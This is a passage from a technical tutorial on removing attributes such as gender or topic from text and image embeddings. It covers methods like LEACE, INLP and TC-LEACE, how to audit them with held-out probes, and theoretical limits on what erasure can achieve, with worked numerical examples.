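### When topic is part of ideology

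The main objection to removing topic is that political parties differ in what they talk about as well as in how they talk about it. If one party gives most of its speeches on immigration and another on health care, that choice is evidence of their priorities. Removing topic also removes this part of their ideology from the embeddings.

Removing topic leaves mostly framing, the emphasis of some aspects of an issue over others. In *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022) give the example that American liberals tend to present immigrants as victims, while conservatives often present them as criminals. Both are talking about immigration, so a broad topic label doesn't capture the difference.

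A small example shows the difference between the two. Suppose the first number in each speech's embedding represents topic (+1 for immigration, −1 for health care) and the second represents framing. Parties A and B give the same number of speeches. Party A devotes 75% of its speeches to immigration and party B 25%. On both topics, framing is 0.3 for party A and −0.3 for party B.

Before removal, party A's average speech is at (0.5, 0.3) and party B's is at (−0.5, −0.3), so the parties differ by 1.0 in topic and 0.6 in framing.

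We can now remove topic by subtracting each topic's average speech from the speeches on that topic, as Ash and Chen did with cases. LEACE would give the same result here because the first number identifies the topic exactly.

1. Party A gives three-quarters of the immigration speeches, so their average framing is 0.75×0.3 + 0.25×(−0.3) = 0.15. Subtracting it leaves party A at 0.15 and party B at −0.45 on immigration.
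2. The average framing on health care is −0.15. Subtracting it leaves party A at 0.45 and party B at −0.15.
3. Party A's average over all its speeches is now 0.75×0.15 + 0.25×0.45 = 0.225, and party B's is −0.225.

Subtracting the average removes the difference in topic, as intended, but also shrinks the difference in framing from 0.6 to 0.45. Party A gives most of the immigration speeches, so their average leans toward party A's framing, and subtracting it removes some of that framing.

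In this example, the share of the framing difference that disappears is the square of the correlation between party and topic. The correlation is 0.5, so a quarter disappears. If party A gave 90% of its speeches on immigration and party B gave 10%, the correlation would be 0.8 and 64% would disappear.

Comparing the parties within each topic avoids the loss. After removal, they still differ by 0.6 on both immigration and health care. The difference shrinks only when the researcher averages over each party's speeches and the parties have different mixtures of topics. If she gives the two topics equal weight, party A's average is (0.15 + 0.45)/2 = 0.3 and party B's is −0.3, which restores the original difference.

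| How the researcher compares the parties | Difference in topic | Difference in framing |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Topic removed, average over all speeches | 0 | 0.45 |
| Topic removed, equal weight for each topic | 0 | 0.6 |

Whether to remove topic therefore depends on the research question.

- **How do parties differ when they discuss the same issue?** Removing topic is appropriate, provided that the researcher then compares the parties within topics or gives each topic the same weight for every party.
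- **How far apart are the parties overall?** Topic should stay, because a party's choice of issues is part of the answer. The researcher can also report the two parts separately, by comparing how often each party discusses each topic and then how it frames them.
- **How do people differ when someone else sets the topic?** Removing topic costs little, because the topic says little about the person. The applicants' essays fit this description, and there the method of Kumar and colleagues improved accuracy on new prompts. Reddit users choose what to discuss, and there it did not.

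Appeals judges are closer to the essay writers than to politicians, because they have little control over which cases reach them. Removing topic should therefore hide less of a judge's ideology than of a senator's.

The distinction between topic and framing also depends on how narrow the topics are. With broad categories such as the 21 policy areas, a speech about crimes by immigrants and a speech about the hardships of refugees may both count as immigration, so removing topic leaves the difference between them intact. A topic model with hundreds of topics might put them in separate topics, as it might "tax relief" and "tax cuts". A researcher can check whether the results depend on this choice by repeating the analysis with broader and narrower topics.

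Researchers can also hold the topic fixed instead of removing it. Hofmann and colleagues took up to 1,000 political terms a year, such as "abortion" and "social security", and computed an average BERT vector for each term in each of Reddit's political forums. They trained a network to predict which forums shared many users, while limiting how many dimensions of the vectors it could use. Using between 6 and 19 dimensions, depending on the year, worked almost as well as using all 768, with an average AUC of 0.692 compared with 0.698 for the full vectors.

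They interpret these few dimensions as the ideological part of the embeddings. Comparing forums term by term reduces the influence of topic but does not eliminate it, because the same term can appear in discussions of different subtopics. Forums may also share users for reasons other than ideology, such as an interest in the same country's politics.

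## Checking whether the information is gone

Many removal methods stop when some classifier can no longer predict the attribute, so that classifier's failure says little about the result. An audit needs data and classifiers that played no part in the removal:

1. Set some data aside before fitting the removal method.
2. Train new probes on the altered embeddings, both linear and nonlinear.
3. Compare their accuracy on held-out data with the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.
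4. Check whether items still cluster by the attribute and whether they still have the same neighbours.
5. Repeat the tests on data from another source.

### Why LEACE needs separate data

A linear probe trained on the same embeddings used to fit LEACE always fails, with an AUC of exactly 0.5. LEACE has given the groups equal averages, so training can't improve on giving every item the same score. This would happen even if someone had accidentally shuffled the gender labels before fitting LEACE. A probe for the shuffled labels would still score 0.5, although the projection would have left gender almost untouched.

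Testing that probe on new texts doesn't help, because it gives them all the same score too. The probe needs to be trained on data that wasn't used to fit the removal method. *MANCE* (2026), a paper on nonlinear erasure, fits each removal method on a training set, uses a validation set only to decide when to stop training the probes, and reports leakage on a test set. This keeps the test data separate, but a linear probe trained on the same set as LEACE would still be guaranteed to fail.

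He and colleagues used a stricter design on photographs of celebrities. They fitted LEACE on one group of people, trained the probes on a second and tested them on a third. Their data covered 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and four image encoders. On the data used to fit LEACE, the linear probe's AUC was exactly 0.5 every time. On new people, separately trained linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

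Splitting the data by person prevents a probe from scoring well by identifying people whose data was in the training set. The equivalent for text is to split by author.

### Training new probes

A probe trained on the original embeddings can fail on the altered ones even when they still contain the attribute. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of an embedding that records an attribute y twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first number makes a probe that uses only that number useless, but a new probe can use the second. Mean Projection would remove both copies, because the difference between the group averages points along (1, 1).

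Jiang found the same pattern in the internal vectors of small sequence models. One model tracked whether it had read an odd or even number of 1s. A probe for this scored 0.987. After Jiang deleted the direction that probe used, a new probe scored 0.988.

Real embeddings spread an attribute over far more than two numbers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested a method called SFID on CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. SFID finds the 100 numbers, out of 512 in each CLIP embedding, that best predict an attribute and replaces them with neutral averages. The researchers trained linear probes on embeddings of face photographs after applying SFID and, separately, after deleting ten directions found by INLP. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

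| Attribute | Guessing | Original | 100 numbers replaced | Ten directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.0 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 59.3 |
| Race, seven groups | 14.3 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 19.1 |
| Age, nine groups | 11.1 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 29.6 |

Replacing the 100 most predictive numbers barely changed the results. The researchers conclude that each attribute occupies a subspace of several directions, but the test only shows that the attribute is not confined to those 100 positions. It could still lie along a single direction, because one direction, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), can involve every number in the vector. INLP also tends to delete more directions than necessary, as it did with BERT biographies, so the ten directions are not a good estimate of how many the attribute occupies.

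### Choosing nonlinear probes

Linear probes are a sufficient check only if every later use of the embeddings is linear. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a neural network still predicted gender from GloVe vectors with 81.6% accuracy after Mean Projection and 85% after INLP.

One type of nonlinear probe isn't enough either. *Null It Out* reports that a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel did no better than chance at predicting gender from the INLP vectors, so an auditor who ran only that probe would have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone.

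An auditor can instead run several probes and report the highest accuracy, as Akbari et al. do. With a small test set, this can produce false alarms. On 1,000 texts split equally between two groups, a probe that only guesses will usually be right 47% to 53% of the time. The best of ten such probes will average about 52.4% if their errors are independent. He et al. avoid this by choosing the best probe on validation data before testing it. They also repeat their attack with permuted labels to estimate how well it could do by luck.

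A powerful probe can also succeed by memorising individual words. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task for parts of speech, each word gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 85% on real tags and 80% on random ones would have a selectivity of only 5 points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe relied on the property in question.

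*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't much resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the ideal model only has to memorise each word's tag.

Selectivity matters less in an audit of removal than in linguistic research. A linguist wants to know what the embeddings represent, and a probe that memorises words makes that harder to tell. In an audit, if a probe can recover gender from new applicants' CVs, a screener might too, whether or not the probe did it by memorising words.

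### Clusters and neighbours

Search and clustering rely on the distances between embeddings, so an audit should test those distances as well. Gonen and Goldberg did so for hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, the two best-known debiasing methods of the time. Hard debiasing deletes a gender direction from the vectors of gender-neutral words, while GN-GloVe tries to confine gender to one coordinate of each vector during training.

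They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", and labelled the others by their positions along he − she in the original embeddings. They then ran three tests:

- **Clustering.** They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and used k-means to sort them into two clusters, without using the labels.
- **Classification.** They trained a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000.
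- **Neighbours.** They calculated the share of male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated it with the word's original gender position.

| Test | word2vec | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the right cluster, % | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Words classified correctly, % | 98.3 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
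| Neighbour correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Most of the gender signal remained after either method. Which method removed more depends on the test. GN-GloVe broke up the clusters more than hard debiasing did, but the classifier could still label almost all of its words by gender.

WEAT gave a similar result. Gonen and Goldberg compared men's and women's first names, because debiasing had already dealt with words like "girl" and "brother". Compared with women's names, men's names were still more strongly associated with career than family, with mathematics than art, and with science than art. All three associations were statistically significant for both methods, although the last was borderline after hard debiasing (p = 0.047).

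Words with similar gender associations usually have other things in common, so a word's neighbours can still indicate its gender association after the gender component is removed. Suppose the first number in an embedding is gender and the second runs from machines to care. Let nurse be (−0.3, 0.9), midwife (−0.2, 0.8), mechanic (0.3, −0.9) and welder (0.2, −0.8). Deleting the first number leaves 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.8, so nurse is still close to midwife, and mechanic to welder. A classifier that learns to prefer mechanics to nurses will therefore also prefer welders to midwives, even without the gender component. Gonen and Goldberg consider this a more likely route to discrimination than a direct link between "nurse" and "she", and give the example of a CV classifier trained on biased data.

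However, these tests can't separate gender stereotypes from ordinary similarity between words. The most male-biased words included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female-biased included "bra" and "breastfeeding". A classifier could sort many such words by subject alone. The result still matters to employers, because a screener can use the same clues, but linguists have reason to be more cautious about calling everything the classifier finds "gender".

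*Null It Out* repeated the tests on GloVe after 35 rounds of INLP, with much more mixed results. The V-measure of overlap between clusters and gender groups fell from 100% to 0.31%, and none of the three WEAT associations was still significant. But the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. The paper points out that "chemist" may count as male-biased on this measure just because it is close to other scientific words that were originally male-biased. Good embeddings should keep "chemist" near those words, so we shouldn't expect this correlation to fall to zero.

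### When a probe uses a correlated feature

A probe for gender may be detecting profession instead. This is unsurprising if profession improves its accuracy, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can happen even when gender alone would give perfect accuracy.

For example, let the first number in an embedding represent gender (positive for men) and the second profession (1 for surgeons, −1 for nurses). Male surgeons are at (1, 1), female nurses at (−1, −1), male nurses at (3, −1) and female surgeons at (−3, 1). The sign of the first number is enough to tell men from women. But a linear support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups:

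- With the first number alone, the closest people are 1 away from the boundary.
- With equal weight on both numbers, along the direction (0.71, 0.71), everyone is 1.41 away.

The classifier gives profession as much weight as gender because profession correctly predicts gender for the people closest to the original boundary. INLP would then delete a direction that combines profession and gender equally.

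The same correlation makes a probe's accuracy after removal hard to interpret. Suppose that knowing someone's profession lets you guess their gender correctly 80% of the time. A probe could then reach 80% accuracy on embeddings that contain profession and no other trace of gender. In experiments with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, Kumar, Tan and Sharma found that the probe's accuracy after adversarial training stopped falling at a level that depended on this correlation. But 80% accuracy doesn't prove that only profession is left, because a probe can get the same result on embeddings that still contain gender directly.

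They suggest checking how a classifier does on the people who break the pattern, in this case male nurses and female surgeons:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy on these people / accuracy of a clean classifier on these people|

A clean gender probe is trained only on people with the same profession, so it can't use profession to predict gender. If the ordinary probe is correct on 60% of the exceptions (people whose gender is unusual for their profession) and the clean one on 80%, the score is |1 − 0.6/0.8| = 0.25. A score of zero means the ordinary probe does as well on the exceptions as the clean one. The same formula works for a profession classifier, with the roles of gender and profession swapped.

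Probing within a single profession after removal is also useful, since it can reveal conditional leakage that a probe of the whole collection misses.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma also propose testing a removal method on a task classifier that ignores the attribute, to see whether removal makes the classifier depend on it. INLP failed this test. In one experiment, the task was to detect number words in sentences, and the unwanted attribute was sentence length. The two labels agreed 80% of the time. The original classifier ignored length, but by the time INLP began to reduce its accuracy, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%. The common rule of stopping INLP when task accuracy starts to fall would therefore have left the classifier more dependent on length than before.

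### Combining several predictions

Linear guardedness protects against a single linear score, but a later system may make several predictions. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that these predictions can together reveal the attribute.

Suppose half the men are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the women are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded. An employer trains one linear classifier that recommends people for sales if the first number is positive, and another that recommends them for research if the second is positive. Each recommends half the men and half the women. But every man gets the same answer from both classifiers and every woman gets different answers, so anyone who sees both answers can tell the person's gender.

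A single classifier with four categories can leak the information in the same way. Its scores are linear, but picking the highest-scoring category is a nonlinear step, and here each category could correspond to one of the four clusters.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove a limit on how much information about an attribute can leak into a single yes-or-no prediction. For example, if there are as many men as women and no linear classifier predicts gender with more than 52% accuracy, the shares of men and women who get a "yes" from any linear classifier differ by at most 4 percentage points.

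LEACE's guarantee about loss does not ensure that this result's condition on accuracy holds, because a linear rule can beat chance even when the groups' averages are equal. An auditor who relies on the 4-point limit therefore has to measure accuracy on new data.

The researchers tested the theory on BERT embeddings of biographies after R-LACE had removed gender. For 15 randomly chosen pairs of professions, the predictions of ordinary profession classifiers leaked little about gender. The researchers then trained classifiers to form whatever categories best revealed gender. With four to eight categories, these recovered almost all the gender information. This shows that someone who wants to recover gender can do so, but not that an ordinary classifier with eight professions would leak as much. An employer can check how much a screener leaks by training a probe to predict gender from all of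 the screener's outputs together.

### Repeating the audit on new data

A removal method that passes an audit on one collection may not work on another. Zhao, Li and colleagues identified the 100 dimensions of CLIP's embeddings that best predicted gender in each of two photograph collections. Only 40 dimensions were on both lists, compared with about 20 expected by chance. A method fitted to one collection may therefore miss some of the gender information in the other.

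Leakage can also be specific to one collection, as when Elazar and Goldberg's attackers for gender and age did much worse on new authors. The auditor should test the new data both with the old probes, to see whether the patterns they learned carry over, and with newly trained ones, to see whether the altered embeddings leak in some other way.

### What each check can show

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
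|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on LEACE's fitting data | That the software worked | Any leakage on new data |
| New linear probe on held-out data | Linear leakage | Nonlinear patterns |
| Several nonlinear probes on held-out data | Leakage that these probes can learn | Patterns that need another type of probe or more data |
| Probe among items with the same task label | Leakage that the task label does not explain | Whether the probe uses some other correlated feature |
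| Clustering | Whether the attribute still dominates distances | Weaker leakage, which a classifier may still find |
| Neighbours | Whether items stay close to others with the same attribute | Whether the cause is the attribute or a shared subject |
| WEAT | Associations between the chosen sets of words | Associations among other words |
| Probe on all of a later system's outputs | What that system reveals about the attribute | What another system could recover from the same embeddings |
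| Repeating the audit on another source | Whether the removal carries over to that source | Leakage in sources nobody has tested |

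## Why removing an attribute takes task information with it

If most surgeons in a set of biographies are men and most nurses are women, the average embeddings of men's and women's biographies differ partly because surgeons' and nurses' biographies differ. Removing the direction of that difference to hide gender therefore also removes some information about profession.

### An example with an 80–20 split

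Let w be a person's profession (+1 for surgeons, −1 for nurses) and z their gender (+1 for men, −1 for women). Half of the people are surgeons, half are men, and w and z agree for 80% of them. Each person's embedding is (w, z) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each number.

One number represents profession and another represents gender, so the two look easy to separate. The sign of the profession number alone gives the right profession 98% of the time.

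But the first number also has a covariance with gender, because most surgeons are men. The covariance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the first number and 1 for the second. Linear guardedness therefore requires deleting the direction (0.6, 1), which leaves only one quantity:

s = x₁ − 0.6 x₂

This is true of Mean Projection, LEACE and SPLICE. Holstege and colleagues proved that an unpenalised linear classifier, refitted after the removal, makes the same predictions whichever of the three methods is used.

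| Group | Share of people | Average s | Profession right, using the sign of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 40% | 0.4 | 75% |
| Female surgeons | 10% | 1.6 | over 99% |
| Female nurses | 40% | −0.4 | 75% |
| Male nurses | 10% | −1.6 | over 99% |

The average for men is 0.8×0.4 + 0.2×(−1.6) = 0, and the average for women is also 0, so gender is linearly guarded. Accuracy on profession has fallen from 98% to 80%. The whole loss comes from male surgeons and female nurses, the people who fit the pattern, because subtracting 0.6 x₂ reduces the distance between these two groups from 2 to 0.8.

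The size of the loss depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.5, accuracy after removal would be 97%, because a gap of 0.8 would still be wide enough to tell the groups apart. This may partly explain why Akbari and colleagues found smaller losses with more capable language models, whose embeddings separate such information more cleanly.

Gender has not gone either. Among surgeons, the men average 0.4 and the women 1.6, so s separates them with an AUC of 0.93.

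Deleting only the second number would have worked better in both respects. Accuracy on profession would have stayed at 98%, and among surgeons the first number contains no information about gender. Across the whole collection, one can still guess gender from the first number with 79% accuracy, but only because it reveals profession. Guessing gender from profession alone would be right 80% of the time.

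### Imputation and conditional leakage

He et al. distinguish two ways of learning an attribute. **Imputation** is guessing the attribute from the task label, as in guessing that a surgeon is a man. **Conditional leakage** is the extra information about the attribute that the embedding gives someone who already knows the task label.

Imputation alone can reach an AUC of

½ + |β|/2

where β is the share of men who are surgeons minus the share of women who are. Here β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the ceiling is 0.80. A probe that beats the ceiling proves that there is conditional leakage, but a probe that falls short of it proves nothing. In the example, ranking everyone by s identifies gender with an AUC of only 0.56. An auditor who compared this with 0.80 would pass the embeddings, despite the AUC of 0.93 among surgeons.

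He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods. The proof splits the covariance between any linear score s and the attribute into two parts:

Cov(s, z) = average of Cov(s, z | w) + Cov(E[s | w], E[z | w])

The first part is the covariance within each profession. The second comes from the difference between the professions' averages. In the example, surgeons average 0.64 on s and 0.6 on z, and nurses average −0.64 and −0.6, so the second part is 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.384. The first part is −0.384, so they sum to zero.

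Linear guardedness requires a linear score to have the same average for men and women. Suppose the task is to predict which of two professions a person has, and profession is correlated with gender. If the score still has different averages for the two professions, the different mix of professions among men and women creates a gap between their average scores. A difference between men and women in the same profession must then cancel that gap. Removing both differences requires giving up the linear signal about profession.

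A similar argument applies to nonlinear methods that make the embedding fully independent of the attribute. If such an embedding still contains information about a task label that is correlated with the attribute, it must contain information about the attribute among items with the same task label.

If the task and the attribute are uncorrelated, removing the attribute no longer conflicts with keeping task information, but the embedding may still reveal the attribute to someone who knows the task label. This is called conditional leakage. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, half of each group are men, and an embedding records only whether a person belongs to one of two categories, male surgeons or female nurses. The embedding alone reveals nothing about gender, but anyone who also knows the person's profession can work out their gender.

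### Removing the attribute within each task label

He and colleagues' alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, removes conditional leakage and leaves imputation alone:

1. Compute the covariance between embedding and gender among surgeons, and again among nurses.
2. Delete both of these directions with LEACE's formula.

Ordinary LEACE software can do this if the user gives it two columns of labels. The first column contains z minus the surgeons' average z for each surgeon, and 0 for each nurse. The second contains z minus the nurses' average z for each nurse, and 0 for each surgeon.

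In the example, both covariances point along (0, 1), so TC-LEACE deletes only that direction. The new vector is (x₁, 0.48 x₁), where 0.48 x₁ is the best linear prediction of the second number from the first. Accuracy on profession stays at 98%.

Fitting the map requires texts labelled with both the task and the attribute, but the fitted map works on new texts without labels. Like LEACE, it protects only against linear classifiers, and this protection is exact only on the data used to fit it.

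TC-LEACE would also solve the earlier problem of tweets and bills that cover different subjects. In that example, the average tweet and the average bill differed by (1, 4), which mixes subject with source. Within each subject, they differ by (0, 4), so deleting that direction leaves the subject intact. However, this method requires subject labels, which researchers often don't have.

TC-LEACE is a poor choice when the task label itself is biased. If the label is a past hiring score that favoured men, TC-LEACE is designed to keep any gender information in the score.

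### Tests on X-rays and photographs

He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on image embeddings. The mathematics is the same for text embeddings, but the effects may differ in size.

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The two were strongly correlated, as 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Imputation could therefore reach an AUC of 0.886.

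The table gives AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The last two rows use the better of a linear classifier and a neural network.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

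TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of the linear classifier's loss and had about the same conditional leakage as LEACE. An audit that did not account for the diagnosis would have ranked the two methods wrongly, because TC-LEACE has the higher AUC in the third row.

TC-LEACE mainly helps linear classifiers. The gain is much smaller for a neural network, which lost only 0.021 after LEACE and 0.015 after TC-LEACE. A neural network can also still recover information about the tube after either method.

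Neither method fully protected new patients, even against linear classifiers. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis had an AUC of 0.606 after LEACE and 0.624 after TC-LEACE. Only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so TC-LEACE had to estimate one of its 768-dimensional directions from about 100 images. When He and colleagues fitted both methods on the embeddings to be released, the linear attacker's AUC in the two diagnosis groups was 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The remaining leakage after TC-LEACE was therefore mostly due to the small sample, while some of the leakage after LEACE came from the method itself.

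They also tested a method that subtracts from each image embedding the part predicted by the attribute. It increased conditional leakage, raising a neural network's AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the original embeddings. For example, suppose an embedding contains only profession, +1 or −1, with the same 80–20 split as before. Men average 0.6 and women −0.6. Subtracting these averages puts male surgeons at 0.4 and female surgeons at 1.6, so the embedding now reveals gender among surgeons when it didn't before. Ash and Chen's centring of court opinions is the same kind of subtraction and carries the same risk.

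The second test used their 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage, measured by how far the attackers' AUC exceeded 0.5. For a linear classifier, most of the loss in task AUC came from comparing images with different attribute values, such as smiling faces with high cheekbones and unsmiling faces without them. This part of the loss averaged 0.011 to 0.014 over all pairs and 0.031 to 0.039 in the most correlated third.

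TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of that loss in the most correlated third of task-attribute pairs, made almost no difference in the middle third, and did very slightly worse than LEACE in the least correlated third. Over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method is worth using only if the task and attribute are strongly correlated.

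Before removing an attribute, a user can estimate how much loss will come from comparisons between images with different attribute values. He and colleagues derived a formula for this that needs only the share of images with each combination of task label and attribute, and the classifier's AUC within each attribute group. On the photographs, its estimates for LEACE were off by about 0.003 on average. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146 from these comparisons. The measured loss from them was 0.128, out of a total loss of 0.176 for the linear classifier.

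### A floor under the error rate

In the surgeon example, linear guardedness lowered accuracy by 18 points. Full independence from gender would lower it by at least 28 points, whatever the method. This follows from a theorem in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019).

If an embedding is independent of gender, any classifier that uses it must label the same share of men and women as surgeons. Call this share r. Since 80% of the men are surgeons, the classifier must be wrong about at least |0.8 − r| of the men. Since 20% of the women are surgeons, it must be wrong about at least |r − 0.2| of the women. Whatever r is, these add up to at least 0.6. In general:

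error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates

A base rate is the share of a group with a positive label. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the average error is at least 30%, so accuracy can't exceed 70%.

The classifier that used the sign of s reached 80% accuracy because men and women can have equal averages without being labeled surgeons at the same rate. It labels about 60% of the men and 40% of the women as surgeons. This difference lowers Zhao and Gordon's bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates from 0.6 to about 0.4. The classifier's error rate is about 20% in each group, so the sum is close to that limit.

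The theorem assumes two groups and a yes-or-no task, but nothing about the encoder or the removal method. In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) show that the bound can't be improved and that a linear program can compute the equivalent bound for more than two groups.

The floor on errors vanishes if the base rates are equal. It also doesn't apply if the goal is only to remove conditional leakage, because a perfect classifier is then allowed. And the theorem counts errors against the recorded labels, so if those labels understate how many women are qualified, some predictions counted as errors are correct.

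The theorem also doesn't determine how much accuracy a classifier will lose in a particular case when an attribute is removed, since the classifier may already make more errors than the theorem's minimum. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on US census records to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. They then added an adversary trained to predict gender.

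| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference in predicted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Even with no adversary, the groups' errors added up to 0.275, above the minimum of 0.197 possible under full parity. Removing most of the difference between men and women lowered accuracy by about one point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and removed almost none of the remaining difference.

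### How much information must go

Zhao and Gordon's bound concerns one task. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much information of any kind an embedding can keep once the attribute has completely gone. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Their limit is

I(new embedding; x) ≤ H(x | z)

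H(x | z) is the uncertainty about the original embedding x that remains once the attribute z is known, as in the theory of the conditional autoencoder.

Without noise, the surgeon example has four possible embeddings, with shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, so each embedding carries an average of 1.72 bits of information. Once a person's gender is known, only their profession is uncertain, and its 80–20 split carries 0.72 bits. Removing gender perfectly must therefore discard at least the difference, which is one bit.

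Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give a recipe for reaching the limit when the groups have the same set of probabilities, even if they belong to different values. That is the case here, because 80% of men are surgeons and 20% are nurses, and the split is reversed for women. The recipe gives the more common embedding in each group one new value and the less common embedding another. Male surgeons and female nurses therefore become "A", while female surgeons and male nurses become "B".

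The new value is "A" for 80% of men and 80% of women, so on its own it reveals nothing about gender. But it is also "A" for 80% of surgeons and 80% of nurses, so it reveals nothing about profession either and is useless for the task. Anyone who already knows a person's profession can also work out their gender from the new value. The limit counts bits regardless of which ones the user needs, so reaching it doesn't guarantee a useful embedding.

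The autoencoder from Simai and colleagues has the same aim, and its ideal version has the same problem. A trained network does not have to reach this extreme, and theirs kept most of the profession information in biographies.

If some leakage is allowed, an embedding that keeps u bits must leak at least u − H(x | z) bits about the attribute. An embedding that records only profession keeps 1 bit, so it must leak at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about gender. Profession reveals exactly that much about gender, so no other embedding that keeps 1 bit can leak less.

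These results assume a finite number of possible embeddings, each occurring in only one group. This is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary of static word vectors. If the groups overlap, so that an embedding doesn't determine someone's gender, perfect removal can discard less than one bit. If the groups' distributions differ however the values are relabeled, no method reaches the limit, and the researchers' method assigns some of the new values at random.

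They also had to estimate the distributions from samples when they worked with real embeddings. They removed gender from GloVe vectors and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments. Their method hid both attributes better than earlier methods and kept about as much other information as the earlier nonlinear ones.

### Hiding everything except the task

A company that shares embeddings may want them to reveal only the task label, rather than just hide one named attribute. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved that useful embeddings can't reveal only the label under realistic conditions.

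In the theorem, an embedding's usefulness is the factor by which it multiplies the accuracy of a guess. If a classifier gets a balanced yes-or-no task right 80% of the time instead of 50%, the factor is 1.6. The theorem then implies that there is some other attribute that the embedding can make at least 1.6 times as easy to guess correctly, for someone who already knows the task label.

The theorem rules out any guarantee that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the task. It doesn't identify which other attribute they reveal, which could be gender or some contrived property of no practical interest, so hiding gender may still be possible.

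The proof assumes that every label has some chance of being correct for every input. This is plausible for subjective labels such as the emotion in a text, or when annotators make mistakes. If the input determines the label, the company can avoid the limit by sharing the label instead of an embedding, but the recipient then can't use the label for anything else.

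## Measuring what was lost

When an attribute overlaps with one task, theory gives the minimum loss from removing it. Users have to measure the actual loss in their own embeddings, including damage to words and tasks they weren't thinking about.

### How far the vectors move

The simplest measure is mean vector displacement, the average distance between each vector v_i and its altered version v_i':

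MVD = (1/N) Σ ‖v_i − v_i'‖

When a method deletes perpendicular directions, each vector moves by the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates along them. A word with coordinates of 0.08 and 0.06 along two directions moves 0.08 if the method deletes only the first, and √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10 if it deletes both.

How far embeddings move is, by itself, a poor measure of how much useful information they lose. Subtracting the same vector from every embedding moves them all but leaves the distances between them unchanged. SPLICE moves embeddings further than LEACE does but preserves more of the information needed for the task.

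Neighbour stability is closer to what search and clustering depend on. It is the share of a word's k nearest neighbours that are still among its k nearest after removal:

NS(w) = |N_k before ∩ N_k after| / k

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of "nurse" are "midwife", "doctor", "caregiver", "receptionist" and "hairdresser", and after removal "surgeon" and "paramedic" replace the last two. Three of the five neighbours remain, so stability is 3/5 = 0.6, even though the user wanted this change. A low score is therefore a reason to read the lists of neighbours, and a score near 1 may only mean that the method removed very little.

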